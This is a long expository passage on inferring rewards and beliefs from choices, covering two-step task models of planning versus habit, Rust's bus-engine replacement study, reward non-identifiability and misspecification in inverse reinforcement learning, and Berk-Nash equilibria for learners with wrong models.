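Daw and colleagues had used the same reasoning to rule out pure planning and pure habit, and Feher da Silva and Hare applied it to the hybrid model. In their spaceship task, different images on the first screen could have the same meaning. Model-free learning should strengthen a response to one image, so a win should have less effect when the next trial shows a different one. The effect was about the same either way, which suggests that it came from people's understanding of the task, though a habit could also carry over if people had learned to treat the images as one. Feher da Silva and Hare also looked at the effects of the previous four trials and found that the best-fitting hybrid model's behaviour differed substantially from people's.

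The details of the task determine which patterns are impossible for a model class. In *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) showed that small changes to the design can make a purely model-free agent respond to wins and transitions in the way that normally indicates planning. Researchers therefore need to simulate the model class on the exact version of the task they are using.

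Kastner, Yokota and colleagues (2026) searched more systematically for informative patterns in *The choice-wide behavioral association study*. They counted every sequence of up to four choices in a large existing set of two-step data and checked which were more common in people who reported compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts. An earlier analysis of the same data had concluded that such people plan less. Kastner and colleagues found that these people more often won after a common transition and then switched to the other first symbol. This is odd, because planning and habit both favour staying.

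Kastner and colleagues then fitted the hybrid model to each person and simulated a twin with the fitted parameters. The twins of the more compulsive people also made more of these odd switches but, unlike the real people, they switched more after common transitions without a win as well. The model could represent the odd switches only as a weaker general tendency to repeat choices.

In a further simulation, Kastner and colleagues had all simulated participants plan equally well, but had the more compulsive ones make odd switches more often. They ran the simulation 50 times and fitted the hybrid model to each set of results. In 86% of the runs, the fit showed a statistically significant link between compulsivity and weaker planning. The link in the real data may therefore have nothing to do with planning. The odd switches could reflect, for example, a greater tendency to explore or a wish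 to choose both symbols equally often.

### The best of the candidates

A model comparison would not necessarily have revealed any of this. Daw and colleagues compared their hybrid model with four simpler versions of it, including pure planning and pure model-free learning, and estimated a 92% probability that the hybrid was the most common type in the population. None of the five models allowed for participants misunderstanding the task, so the hybrid could come out as the most common type even if many of them did.

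A model can also beat its rivals and still predict poorly. To judge how well it predicts, a researcher needs to know how predictable people's choices are. Oh and Gobet (2026) suggest in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* that small language models trained on human choices could provide an estimate, at least for the kinds of experiment in their training data. If such a model predicted two-step choices much better than the hybrid did, the hybrid would be missing some pattern in those choices.

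The model could be missing something quite ordinary, such as forgetting. Toyama, Katahira and Ohira (2019) added forgetting to a model of the task in *Reinforcement Learning With Parsimonious Computation and a Forgetting Process*. Their companion paper, *Biases in estimating the balance between model-free and model-based learning systems*, deals with how omissions of this kind distort the estimated balance between planning and habit.

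If the value of a symbol fades while a person isn't choosing it, the symbol they did choose looks better by comparison, and they tend to repeat it whatever the result. Some people also repeat choices through perseveration. If such a person wins more often than not, a model that leaves out both forgetting and perseveration can account for some of the extra repetition only by overestimating the effect of winning, which lowers w. Many versions of the hybrid model now include a perseveration parameter, and a 2025 paper, *Signatures of Perseveration and Heuristic-Based Directed Exploration in Two-Step Sequential Decision Task Behaviour*, also considers deliberate exploration.

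### Evidence that some of the habit is real

The strongest case for habit comes from people who knew almost nothing about the task. In *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022) used a simple version in which the first choice turned on a light to the left or right, and pressing the matching key sometimes paid out. They told participants how to use the keys and that a picture of a coin meant money, but not how the task worked.

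In the first session of 300 trials, 67 healthy volunteers strongly tended to repeat choices that had been rewarded, and whether the transition was common or rare had no clear effect. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues point out that Feher da Silva and Hare's confused planners do respond to the transition. The planner who separates the routes does too, repeating 85% of the time after a win with a common transition and 68% after a win with a rare one. The volunteers also repeated rewarded choices from the start, which seems too early for them to have developed an elaborate false theory.

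Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues then added three planners with false beliefs to their model comparison. All three fitted worse than any of the standard models. Including such planners makes the comparison fairer, but the result rules out only those three false beliefs, and the researchers acknowledge that their search was not exhaustive.

There is at least one simple false belief that neither argument would rule out. Someone might assume that each first choice has its own chance of paying out and that the lights are irrelevant. Their best plan would be to keep a running average of the winnings from each choice, which is what a model-free learner does. They would therefore make the same choices as someone acting from habit, and their assumption seems natural for a person who knows nothing about the task.

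Reaction times show that even in the first session, people had learned to some extent which light to expect. They pressed the second key about 400 milliseconds after a common transition and about 510 after a rare one. Konovalov and Krajbich (2020) likewise report, in *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, that people can know how a task is structured without using that knowledge to choose. But a person can know which light usually comes next and still think it has no bearing on the payout.

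After the third session, Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues explained the task to some of the volunteers. Among those who had shown no significant sign of planning, 21 of 41 began to plan after the explanation, compared with 1 of 16 who did not receive it. Many of them had evidently lacked the right model of the task. About half still did not plan after the explanation, whereas in the experiment by Green, Kersten and Schrater, everyone switched to the right choices once they understood that the outcomes were independent. Some of those who still did not plan may have been confused or thought planning too much trouble, but habit is a reasonable explanation for the rest.

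People with obsessive-compulsive disorder were worse than healthy volunteers at learning to plan from experience alone, but the researchers found no such deficit after explaining how the task worked. People with the disorder may therefore have more difficulty discovering a task's structure than using it.

Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, tested another way planning could resemble habit. A person might plan a whole sequence, such as "X, then the left symbol", and carry it out without checking the screen in between. If they won, they would repeat the sequence, and therefore X, whatever the transition had been. Morris and Cushman replaced the usual win-or-nothing outcome with scores from −5 to 5. In their simulations, this change stopped sequence planning from looking like habit. Their participants still showed the model-free pattern, along with signs of sequence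 planning. This is good evidence that sequence planning doesn't fully explain the pattern, but it doesn't rule out explanations based on beliefs about unlucky symbols or separate routes.

People may also move between the two strategies. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) report in *When models matter* that how much participants planned depended on the demands of the task. A single w for a whole session would then average over different ways of choosing.

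### Adding the misunderstanding to the model

Researchers can include a specific misunderstanding in the model class, as they could with the forager who thought its boxes were linked. For the person who separates the routes, let κ be the share of what they learn about a screen on one route that they apply when they reach it by the other. A person with a correct model has κ = 1, and one who thinks the two routes lead to entirely separate screens has κ = 0.

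In the simplified task, the effect of the last trial on the next first choice then depends only on

w × (1 + κ) / 2.

A researcher who fits the ordinary hybrid model, which assumes that κ is 1, will report this product as the weight. A reported weight of 0.75 could come from someone who understands the task and is a quarter habitual, or equally from a pure planner with a κ of 0.5. These choices cannot identify w and κ separately, but choices on the second screen can, because κ determines how much a win after arriving by one route affects the person's choice after arriving by the other.

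The formula gives a pure planner with a κ between 0 and 1 a reported weight of at least 0.5. The median in the original experiment was 0.39, so if the simplified task is a fair guide, mistakenly separating the routes could not by itself explain that result.

Researchers can also ask people what they believe. *The influence of aerobic exercise on model-based decision making in women*, a study of post-traumatic stress disorder, used the magic carpet story, followed by a seven-question quiz and 25 practice trials. A quiz can catch people who don't know which symbol usually leads where, but someone could answer every question correctly and still think that one symbol is unlucky. An open question about how they decide might reveal beliefs the researchers had not thought of, though people cannot always explain their choices.

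Changing a single belief would be a more direct test. For example, researchers could tell half the participants only that the green screen is the same place whichever symbol leads to it. If people had been separating the routes, a win on green after choosing X should influence what they choose there after arriving from Y. Their reported weight should also rise, even though they plan no more than before.

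## Replacing bus engines: many rewards fit the same decisions

Psychologists can explain the two-step task again and see whether people choose differently, but economists often have only a record of decisions that somebody made at work years earlier. The best-known example is John Rust's study of Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987), Rust inferred from Zurcher's decisions how costly Zurcher thought it was to run an old engine and to replace one.

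### Harold Zurcher's decisions

An old engine needs more repairs and is more likely to break down on the road, but a replacement is expensive. Rust had the company's monthly odometer readings and maintenance records from 1974 to 1985. His main analysis covered 104 buses and about 8,000 monthly decisions, of which only 60 were replacements.

The state in Rust's model is the mileage x since the bus last received an engine, sorted into 90 bins of 5,000 miles. Each month, Zurcher either keeps the engine or replaces it:

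reward for keeping = −c(x) + e(keep)
reward for replacing = −RC + e(replace).

Here c(x) is the monthly cost of running an engine with mileage x, counted from zero for a new engine, and RC is the cost of a replacement. The two e terms are influences that Zurcher could see and Rust could not, such as a mechanic's report of a strange noise. Rust assumed that they follow a Gumbel distribution and that, at a given mileage, this month's influences don't help predict next month's. The second assumption is doubtful because an engine that rattles in March will probably rattle in April. Rawat and Rust call it restrictive and say economists adopt it to keep the calculations manageable.

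With these assumptions, the value of each action and the value of being in each state are

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + g × (average of V(next state))
V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)),

and the manager chooses action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). The discount factor g is the weight of next month's rewards relative to this month's, and the temperature is 1. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this is the same model as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent has no hidden influences but gets a bonus for varying its choices. Results from either field therefore apply to both.

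Rust did not estimate g. He fitted the model once with g at 0.9999, for a manager who cares about the future almost as much as the present, and once with g at 0, for one who ignores the future. With running costs that rise in a straight line, he obtained these estimates:

| | Looks ahead (g = 0.9999) | Ignores the future (g = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a replacement | 9.76 | 7.31 |
| Rise in monthly running cost per 5,000 miles | 0.0026 | 0.0703 |
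| Log-likelihood | −6,055.3 | −6,061.6 |

At 200,000 miles, the estimated monthly running cost is about 1% of the cost of a replacement in the first column and 38% in the second. A manager who ignores the future counts only this month's saving when he replaces an engine, so the model can fit his replacements only if old engines are very expensive to run.

The forward-looking model also fits better. Twice the difference in log-likelihood is 12.8, well above the usual threshold of 3.8. But when Rust split the buses into two samples, the figures were 4.8 for the three newer groups and 3.7 for the oldest, so either sample alone provides modest evidence.

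Splitting the buses into two samples also tested whether one set of parameters described them all. If it did, fitting the samples separately should have improved the fit only slightly. Twice the gain in log-likelihood was 85.5, against a threshold of 9.5 for four extra parameters, so the test firmly rejects a single set. Two of the four parameters describe how far the buses travel each month, and the two samples' cost estimates are within sampling error of each other, so the buses' schedules probably differed more than Zurcher's view of the costs.

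### Two rewards behind the same choices

A smaller version of the problem shows how much of this depends on the assumed form of the costs. Suppose an engine is either new or worn. If the manager keeps it, it will be worn next month, and if he replaces it, the bus will have a new one. The discount factor is 0.9. Consider two reward functions:

| Decision | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a new engine | 0 | 0.9 |
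| Replace a new engine | −2 | −2 |
| Keep a worn engine | −1 | −1.1 |
| Replace a worn engine | −2 | −3 |

A manager with reward A keeps a new engine 80% of the time and a worn one 59% of the time. A manager with reward B does exactly the same, although he appears to enjoy running new engines and to find replacing a worn one much more painful.

To get B from A, choose a number F for each state and add

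g × F(next state) − F(current state)

to the reward for each decision. Here F(new) is 0 and F(worn) is 1. Keeping a new engine therefore adds 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and replacing a worn one adds 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. Computer scientists call this potential shaping.

The addition works like a loan. A manager who keeps an engine receives 0.9 this month and repays 1 next month, when the engine is worn. With a discount factor of 0.9, next month's repayment is worth 0.9 today, so the two amounts cancel and the loan cannot affect his decision.

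The general proof takes a few lines. Suppose the new reward lowers the value of every state s by F(s). The new value of action a is then

r(s, a) + g × F(next) − F(s) + g × (V(next) − F(next)) = Q(s, a) − F(s).

The value of every action in state s falls by the same amount, F(s), so the choice probabilities stay the same. The value of the state also falls by F(s), as we supposed. If the next state is uncertain, the same argument holds for averages over the possible next states. F can be any function of the state, so each reward function has infinitely many equivalents that give the same choice probabilities.

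Economists and computer scientists discovered separately that many rewards fit the same decisions. Rawat and Rust trace the result to Hotz and Miller (1993), Rust (1994), and Magnac and Thesmar (2002) in economics, and to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) in computer science. With 90 mileage bins and two actions, there are 180 rewards to infer from only 90 replacement probabilities, so the probabilities alone cannot determine the rewards uniquely.

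### Why a good fit proves little

Each family of equivalent rewards includes one in which the reward for each action equals the logarithm of the probability that the manager takes it. In the example, this gives −0.23 for keeping a new engine, −1.60 for replacing it, −0.53 for keeping a worn engine and −0.89 for replacing it.

If future states have value 0, the value of the current state is the logarithm of the sum of exp(reward) over the actions. Each reward is ln p, so the sum is the sum of the probabilities, which is 1, and the value is ln 1 = 0. This holds in every state, which is consistent with the assumption. The model therefore gives each action probability exp(ln p) = p, which matches the manager's behaviour exactly.

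*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) builds a practical method on this construction and points out that it covers any policy that gives every action a positive probability. For example, a manager who replaces 90% of new engines and 10% of worn ones has an absurd policy, but the softmax model fits it perfectly by assigning him a preference for replacing new engines.

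The construction also works for any discount factor and any belief about how engines wear, because neither matters when every future state is worth 0. If the reward can take any form, the record therefore contains no information about the manager's patience or beliefs. A manager who ignores the future could have made exactly the same decisions as Zurcher if his running costs followed the right curve. Rust's data are thus evidence only against the combination of ignoring the future and having running costs that rise in a straight line.

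Even without restricting the reward, data from a single environment can test the model's assumption that the recorded state contains everything from the past that matters to the decision. If Zurcher's previous decisions helped to predict his next one among buses with the same mileage, no reward that depends only on mileage and the current action could explain the pattern. Any other test needs either restrictions on the reward or data from a different environment.

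### Restricting the reward

Rust's restrictions leave very little freedom in choosing the reward. He assumed that a replacement costs the same at every mileage. This almost rules out potential shaping, because adding −F(x) to the reward for replacing would make the cost depend on mileage unless F were constant. He also set the running cost of a new engine to zero, which forces that constant to be zero. With straight-line costs, the model has to fit 90 probabilities with two parameters, so it could easily have fitted badly. But with only 60 replacements, a moderate misfit would go undetected.

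More generally, a researcher who knows the discount factor and the agent's beliefs can recover all the rewards from choices if the reward for one action in each state is known. Economists call this action an anchor. The log odds of any two actions give the difference between their values, and the anchor's reward then determines the other rewards. Sometimes there is a natural anchor. Rawat and Rust describe a study of online serial fiction readers that set the reward for giving up on a story to zero.

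An anchor can also be wrong without making the fit worse. Suppose the manager has reward B, perhaps because a worn engine has no resale value. A researcher who assumes that a replacement always costs the same and that a new engine costs nothing to run will infer reward A, which predicts every decision as well as B does.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* allows a wider choice of anchors, including a known average reward over several actions. In medicine, for example, separate records might show how well patients in each condition do on average under their doctors' current practice. That average could replace a guess about the reward for one treatment.

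Researchers can also keep the whole set of possible rewards. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for data from several imperfect agents. They assume an upper limit on how much reward each agent loses by its mistakes, rather than softmax choice, and keep every reward function that respects all the limits. Each additional agent either shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged. A researcher studying bus managers would not have to specify exactly how they make mistakes, but would still have to know how engines wear and how managers discount. If a declared limit is too strict, the set may exclude the true reward.

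### Wrong assumptions about the manager

Now suppose the manager's discount factor is 0.9 but the observer assumes 0.5. To someone with a discount factor of 0.5, a loan of 0.9 repaid with 1 next month is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Rewards A and B, which are equivalent at 0.9, therefore differ by 0.4 for every "keep". Someone with a discount factor of 0.5 would keep a worn engine 65% of the time under reward A and 73% under reward B.

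The observer sees the same choices from a manager with reward A as from one with reward B, so they infer the same reward for both. Since the two rewards are not equivalent at a discount factor of 0.5, the inference must be wrong for at least one manager. The error can also be arbitrarily large. With F(worn) at 100 instead of 1, the gap is 40 for every "keep". Even if the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.89, which is nearly right, the gap still grows with F without limit.

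*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) turns this kind of reasoning into general theorems, building on the pair's conference papers from 2023 and 2024. Skalse and Abate define a behavioural model as a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, given a discount factor and the probabilities of moving between states. The agent's real behavioural model produces the data, and the observer uses an assumed one to find a reward that fits. The assumed model is robust to the difference between the two if the inferred reward is always equivalent to the true one.

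"Equivalent" can mean that two rewards have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The definition of robustness also requires that the assumed model can explain any behaviour the real one might produce, and that fitting the assumed model would recover an equivalent reward if it were correct.

Skalse and Abate analyse the three most common behavioural models:

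- An optimal agent always takes a best action. An observer who assumes this has no guarantee under any misspecification, by either standard of equivalence.
- A Boltzmann-rational agent applies softmax to the values that a perfect planner would calculate, so it takes no account of its own future lapses. Here the observer can have the wrong temperature and still rank all policies correctly. To find the best policies, it is enough that the real agent gives every action some chance and takes the best ones most often.
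- A maximum-entropy agent, like the manager in Rust's model, takes its own future variation into account. The observer can again have the wrong temperature, but any other mistake can change the ranking of policies.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong probabilities of moving between states. The discounting problem comes from potential shaping, as in the example, and arises in any environment where the agent's actions can affect what happens next.

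Wrong transition probabilities cause problems because of another ambiguity, in which different rewards have the same expected value. Suppose a worn engine breaks down in one month out of ten. A manager who loses 10 at each breakdown has the same expected cost as one who pays 1 every month whether or not the engine breaks down, so the two behave identically. If the engine broke down in two months out of ten, the first manager's expected cost would rise to 2 a month, while the second's would stay at 1. An observer with the wrong breakdown rate may therefore confuse managers who want different things.

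Skalse and Abate measure the error in an inferred reward by its distance from the true reward, using a distance that ignores scale and the two ambiguities. The distance is 0 when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. If the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, the observer cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate describe as very large.

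Skalse and Abate also studied small changes in the observed policy. A manager with a slight preference for keeping engines might keep them 50.2% of the time, and one with a slight preference for replacing them might keep them 49.8%. An observer who gets the policy even slightly wrong, for example because the record is short, could infer the opposite preference. The same is true of any behavioural model in which small changes in reward cause small changes in behaviour. But they acknowledge that their proof concerns agents who are almost indifferent to everything, and that such agents are probably rare.

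These theorems cover a single agent that can observe its state, has finitely many states and actions, and discounts exponentially. They describe what an observer learns from unlimited data. Most importantly, they concern the worst case over all reward functions. Skalse and Abate report that their analysis changes little when the observer has some prior knowledge of the reward, but a worst-case result does not show how large the error would be in a particular, tightly restricted model.

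In the two-state example with Rust's restrictions, the error is moderate. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9 infers a replacement cost of 1.72 instead of 2, but infers the running cost of a worn engine correctly. If the company then paid the manager a subsidy of 1 for each replacement, the observer would predict that he keeps 37% of worn engines, when he would actually keep 39%. Restrictions do not always keep the error this small. In Rust's own estimates, changing the discount factor from 0.9999 to 0 multiplied the rise in running costs by 27. Skalse and Abate cite 2021 experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors in the inferred reward, but less wrong models caused smaller ones.

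### What the manager believed

Rust used odometer readings to estimate how quickly the buses accumulated miles, and assumed that Zurcher's expectations matched those estimates. Economists call this assumption rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs about what will happen match the actual probabilities. It is reasonable for a manager who has watched the same buses for years, though experience can also sustain a false belief, as it does for the seller in the next section. The assumption is convenient because it replaces an unknown belief with a measurable frequency. But it also rules out agents who act rationally on false beliefs, which are the agents inverse rational control is meant to find.

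Suppose a manager has reward A but wrongly believes that half of the new engines he keeps will still be as good as new next month. He thinks a replacement will last, so he is more willing to buy one and keeps only 53% of worn engines instead of 59%. He also keeps 82% of new engines instead of 80%. An observer who assumes rational expectations and uses Rust's restrictions will fit these choices perfectly, but will estimate a running cost of 1.45 for a worn engine and a replacement cost of 2.45, when the correct values are 1 and 2. The observer mistakes the manager's optimism about new engines for a greater dislike of worn ones and of paying for replacements.

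Economists can instead ask people what they expect, and record their beliefs as probabilities, as Charles Manski urged in *Measuring Expectations* (2004). A researcher could have asked Zurcher how likely an engine with 150,000 miles was to fail within a year, and used his answer in place of the actual failure rate. The researcher would then only have to infer the costs from his choices. However, people often round their answers to 0%, 50% or 100%, and may not act on the number they give.

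If the reward is known, researchers can infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who assumed that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. They used the directions of the serves to infer how the player thought each direction affected the chance of winning. They also had to restrict the form of the beliefs. The assumption about the reward is much safer in tennis than in bus maintenance, though a player might also want to hide a weak serve for later in the match.

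Another approach uses an exclusion restriction, an assumption that some variable affects the future but not the current reward. Suppose two buses have identical engines with the same mileage, but one is about to move to a longer route. This month's costs are the same for both, so a manager who ignores the future will treat them alike. One who looks ahead may not, because one engine will wear out sooner. The difference in how he treats them is evidence about his patience. Abbring and Daljord (2020) showed that restrictions on the reward can identify the discount factor in this way if the agent has rational expectations. But a manager who doesn't know about the change of route will look as if he ignores the future.

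Observing the same agent in several environments can help as well. Suppose the company buys sturdier engines, half of which are still as good as new after a month, and the manager knows this. He would keep 53% of worn engines with reward A but only 44% with reward B, if B still gives him 0.9 for keeping a new engine. A few hundred decisions would be enough to tell the rewards apart, although no number of decisions about the old engines could. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities identify the reward up to a constant. The result requires the agent to want the same things in both environments and to understand how each one works. If the manager had not yet noticed that the new engines were sturdier, the researcher would infer the wrong reward.

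### Managers who delay or look only a few steps ahead

Exponential discounting is a restrictive assumption because it uses the same g from each month to the next. Many experiments suggest that people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. A common simplification weights this month's reward by 1 and later months by b × g, b × g², and so on. With b at 0.7 and g at 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.63, 0.57 and 0.51.

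A manager with these weights tends to put off replacements. In January, he gives a cost in March only 10% less weight than the same cost in February, so he may plan to replace an engine in February. When February comes, he gives a cost in March 37% less weight than an immediate one, so he waits. A researcher who fitted an exponential model might conclude that the manager considers replacements very expensive.

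*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) widened the model class to include such agents. In one of its examples, a person sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and stops there instead. Another branch of the doughnut shop is closer to where they started. An exponential discounter who knew the area and wanted doughnuts would have gone to the closer branch, so the route is evidence that the person's preferences changed along the way.

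In economics, Fang and Wang (2015) fitted a model with b and g to women's decisions about whether to have a mammogram. They reported that the women were biased towards the present and did not fully anticipate this bias. To separate b from g, they relied on exclusion restrictions and a theorem that such restrictions generally identify the model. Abbring and Daljord (2020) showed that the theorem's definition of "generally" was too weak, because a model could satisfy it and still not be identified anywhere. The theorem therefore does not support Fang and Wang's estimates, though they may still be right.

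People may also plan only a few steps ahead, and the number of steps may vary. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, modelled this with data from 52 people who crossed a simulated road and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. Their model combines several policies with the same reward. For the pedestrians, each policy is based on the total reward over the next 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps, plus a learned estimate of all later reward. A neural network weights the policies according to the current situation.

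On trials not used in the fit, the model's top choice matched the person's action 65% of the time for pedestrians and 72% for drivers. The figures for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight were 55% and 63%. The inferred depth of planning also correlated with self-reported anxiety and impulsivity.

These are large improvements in prediction, but they are weaker evidence that the inferred depth measures how far ahead people were thinking. A mixture of several policies is more flexible than a single policy and might predict better for that reason alone. Because the learned estimate covers everything beyond the last step, even the two-step policy takes some account of the distant future. The inferred reward also depends on the model's assumption that there is no potential shaping, which the data cannot test. A more direct test would limit how far ahead people can see, for example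 by hiding distant cars, and check whether the inferred depth falls while the inferred reward stays the same.

### Which predictions survive

Researchers who only want to predict the manager's response to a new policy may not need to know which reward is right. Suppose the company pays a subsidy of 1 for each replacement. This adds 1 to the reward for replacing in both A and B, so the difference between them is unchanged and still has no effect on choices. Both rewards predict that the manager will keep 39% of worn engines. The two rewards also give the same prediction for any other change that adds a known amount to the reward for each decision, as long as the discount factor and the wear of the engines stay the same.

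The two rewards lead to different predictions when the cost of a replacement is halved. Under reward A the cost falls from 2 to 1, which has the same effect as the subsidy. Under reward B the cost of replacing a worn engine falls from 3 to 1.5, and the manager keeps only 32% of worn engines. The sturdier engines also led to different predictions, because they changed what happens after each decision.

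*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that, if the environment and the discount factor stay the same, all the equivalent rewards also agree on how much better one policy is than another from any starting state. The logarithms of the choice probabilities, which contain no information beyond the behaviour itself, are enough to calculate how much the manager would prefer one replacement schedule to another. Rawat and Rust also cite Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021), who identify further predictions that do not depend on the unidentified part of the reward.

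Predictions about money also require the researcher to convert dollars into units of reward. Suppose the company's accounts show that replacing a worn engine costs $10,000. Under reward A this corresponds to 2 units, so a $5,000 subsidy is worth 1 unit and the manager keeps 39% of worn engines. Under reward B it corresponds to 3 units, so the same subsidy is worth 1.5 units and he keeps 30%. If engine prices had varied, the manager's response would show directly how much a dollar matters to him, and the two rewards would again give the same forecast.

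## The seller who learns from a wrong model of demand

Even long experience like Harold Zurcher's may not correct a false belief, because people consider only some possibilities when they learn. Those possibilities are their own model class, and if it leaves out the truth, more data will not lead them to it.

Suppose a seller has no costs and sells an average of 10 − 2p units a month at price p. Raising the price by 1 therefore loses her 2 sales a month. She is certain that it loses her only 1, so she thinks average sales are a − p and uses her sales figures to learn the intercept a.

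At a price of 2.50, she sells 5 units on average and concludes that a is 7.5. If demand is a − p, the most profitable price is a/2, so she raises her price to 3.75. She expects to sell 3.75 units but sells only 2.5, so she lowers her estimate of a to 6.25 and her price to 3.13. If she keeps relying on her latest average sales, the price rises and falls by smaller and smaller amounts until it settles at 3.33, with her estimate of a at 6.67. At that price she sells the 3.33 units a month she expects, so her sales give her no reason to change anything, although a price of 2.50 would earn her 12.5 a month instead of 11.1.

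### Berk-Nash equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, which *Econometrica* published in 2016, give a general definition of such resting points. An agent is in a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

- The agent's action is the best one given its belief.
- The belief contains only those members of the agent's class that best fit the results of its own actions, meaning those with the lowest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth.

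If the seller's monthly sales vary around their average in a bell curve with a variance of 1, the divergence at price p is half the squared gap between real and expected average sales:

½ × ((10 − 2p) − (a − p))².

This is zero when a = 10 − p, which meets the second condition. The first condition requires p = a/2, and the two together give p = 10/3.

In the lever example, the best-fitting belief about the animal also depended on which situations were in the data, but the experimenter chose the schedule. Here the seller's belief determines her price, her price determines the data she sees, and those data determine her belief. A researcher therefore has to solve for the belief and the price together.

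### A false belief or a hidden cost

An observer who assumes that the seller understands demand will instead attribute her price to a cost per unit. If she has correct beliefs and each unit costs her c, her best price is 2.5 + c/2, so a price of 3.33 implies a cost of 1.67. As in the timing task, a false belief and a cost lead to the same action.

Suppose demand then rises to 14 − 2p.

| Seller | Price before the rise | Price after the rise |
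|---|---|---|
| Assumes a slope of 1, no cost | 3.33 | 4.67 |
| Knows the slope is 2, unit cost of 1.67 | 3.33 | 4.33 |

More generally, a seller who assumes a slope of b and has a unit cost of c settles at

p = (A + b × c) / (b + 2),

where A is the true intercept. If an observer knows how much demand rose, the change in price reveals b. Here the price rises by 1.33 when A rises by 4, so b + 2 is 3 and b is 1. The price level then shows that c is 0.

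The two sellers also take different paths to their new prices. A seller who knows the slope can work out the new demand from one month's average sales and go straight to 4.33. If the seller with the false slope relies on the latest month's sales, she goes to 5.33, then 4.33, then 4.83, gradually approaching 4.67.

### From free beliefs to predicted beliefs

A researcher who could attribute any false belief to the seller would learn little from this experiment. Any demand line whose intercept is 6.67 times its slope makes 3.33 the best price, and after demand rises the researcher could choose another line to fit the new price. If the researcher assumes that the seller has a fixed false slope and learns the intercept, the researcher can infer the slope from the first price and test it against the second. A price of 4.50 after the rise would count against this explanation.

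Esponda and Pouzo make this argument with an instructor who praises or criticises a student after each performance. The performances are independent of each other, so the feedback has no effect. A student who has just done badly usually does better next time anyway, but the instructor overlooks this regression to the mean and credits the criticism. If she criticises the worse half of performances, she concludes that criticism improves the next performance by 0.8 standard deviations.

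A researcher could record this belief, but Esponda and Pouzo warn that extrapolating it to other contexts may lead to mistakes. Suppose a new rule lets her criticise only the worst tenth of performances. These are further below average, so the improvement afterwards is larger. She will come to believe that criticism improves performance by 1.75 standard deviations, more than double her earlier estimate, even though her misunderstanding hasn't changed.

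To make these predictions, the researcher has to know which class of models the agent considers. Esponda and Pouzo compare two misunderstandings of a tax whose rate rises with income. Suppose that a person who earns x pays 0.2x² in tax and puts in effort equivalent to a loss of 0.3x². Someone who understands the tax earns 1. Someone who mistakes her average tax rate for the rate on the next pound settles at 1.25, because the average rate is lower. But someone who thinks the tax is a straight line, and learns its slope from small variations in her income, finds the correct rate at the income she actually has. She earns 1, so her mistake doesn't change her long-run choices.

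The researcher also has to know which data the agent learns from. If half the seller's sales records come from a predecessor who charged 2, she settles at 3.60 instead of 3.33. A researcher who didn't know about the old records would infer that she assumes a slope of 0.78 instead of 1.

Fitting such an agent also takes more computation, because each candidate class has its own equilibrium. *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (2026) develops methods for finding these equilibria when actions have consequences for later decisions, as they did for the bus manager. One version includes a form of softmax choice.

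### When learning does not settle

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles at a Berk-Nash equilibrium. They do not prove that behaviour will settle down, and in one of their examples it cannot settle on a single price.

In that example, a seller can charge only 2 or 10, and sells 34 units on average at the lower price and 2 at the higher. She considers only demand lines with an intercept between 33 and 40 and a slope between 3 and 3.5. If she keeps charging 2, the line that fits best is 40 − 3p. It predicts sales of 10 units at the higher price, which would raise her revenue from 68 to 100, so she switches. At a price of 10 she sells only 2 units, and 2 is the better price on every line that fits this, so she switches back.

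The only equilibrium is a mixture in which she charges 10 one time in 36. She then believes demand is 40 − 3.33p, so the two prices look equally profitable to her. At the higher price she expects sales of 6.67, more than three times what she actually sells. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) points out that Berk-Nash equilibrium requires the agent's belief to fit the data as well as any other in its class, even if that fit is poor.

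Nyarko showed in 1991 that a learner with a wrong model may never settle on an action. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) study the long-run behaviour of such learners more generally in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*. If a seller keeps switching prices, a researcher would do better to model the learning month by month than to compare each price with an equilibrium.

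### Several beliefs that fit equally well

A seller can settle on a false belief even if her model class contains the true demand curve. Suppose she is learning both the intercept and the slope, and has come to believe that demand is 12 − 3p. She thinks the best price is 2, so she charges 2, expects to sell 6 units, and does sell 6. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026) studies learners who know neither the intercept nor the slope of a line, and finds that they typically have many false equilibrium beliefs as well as the true one.

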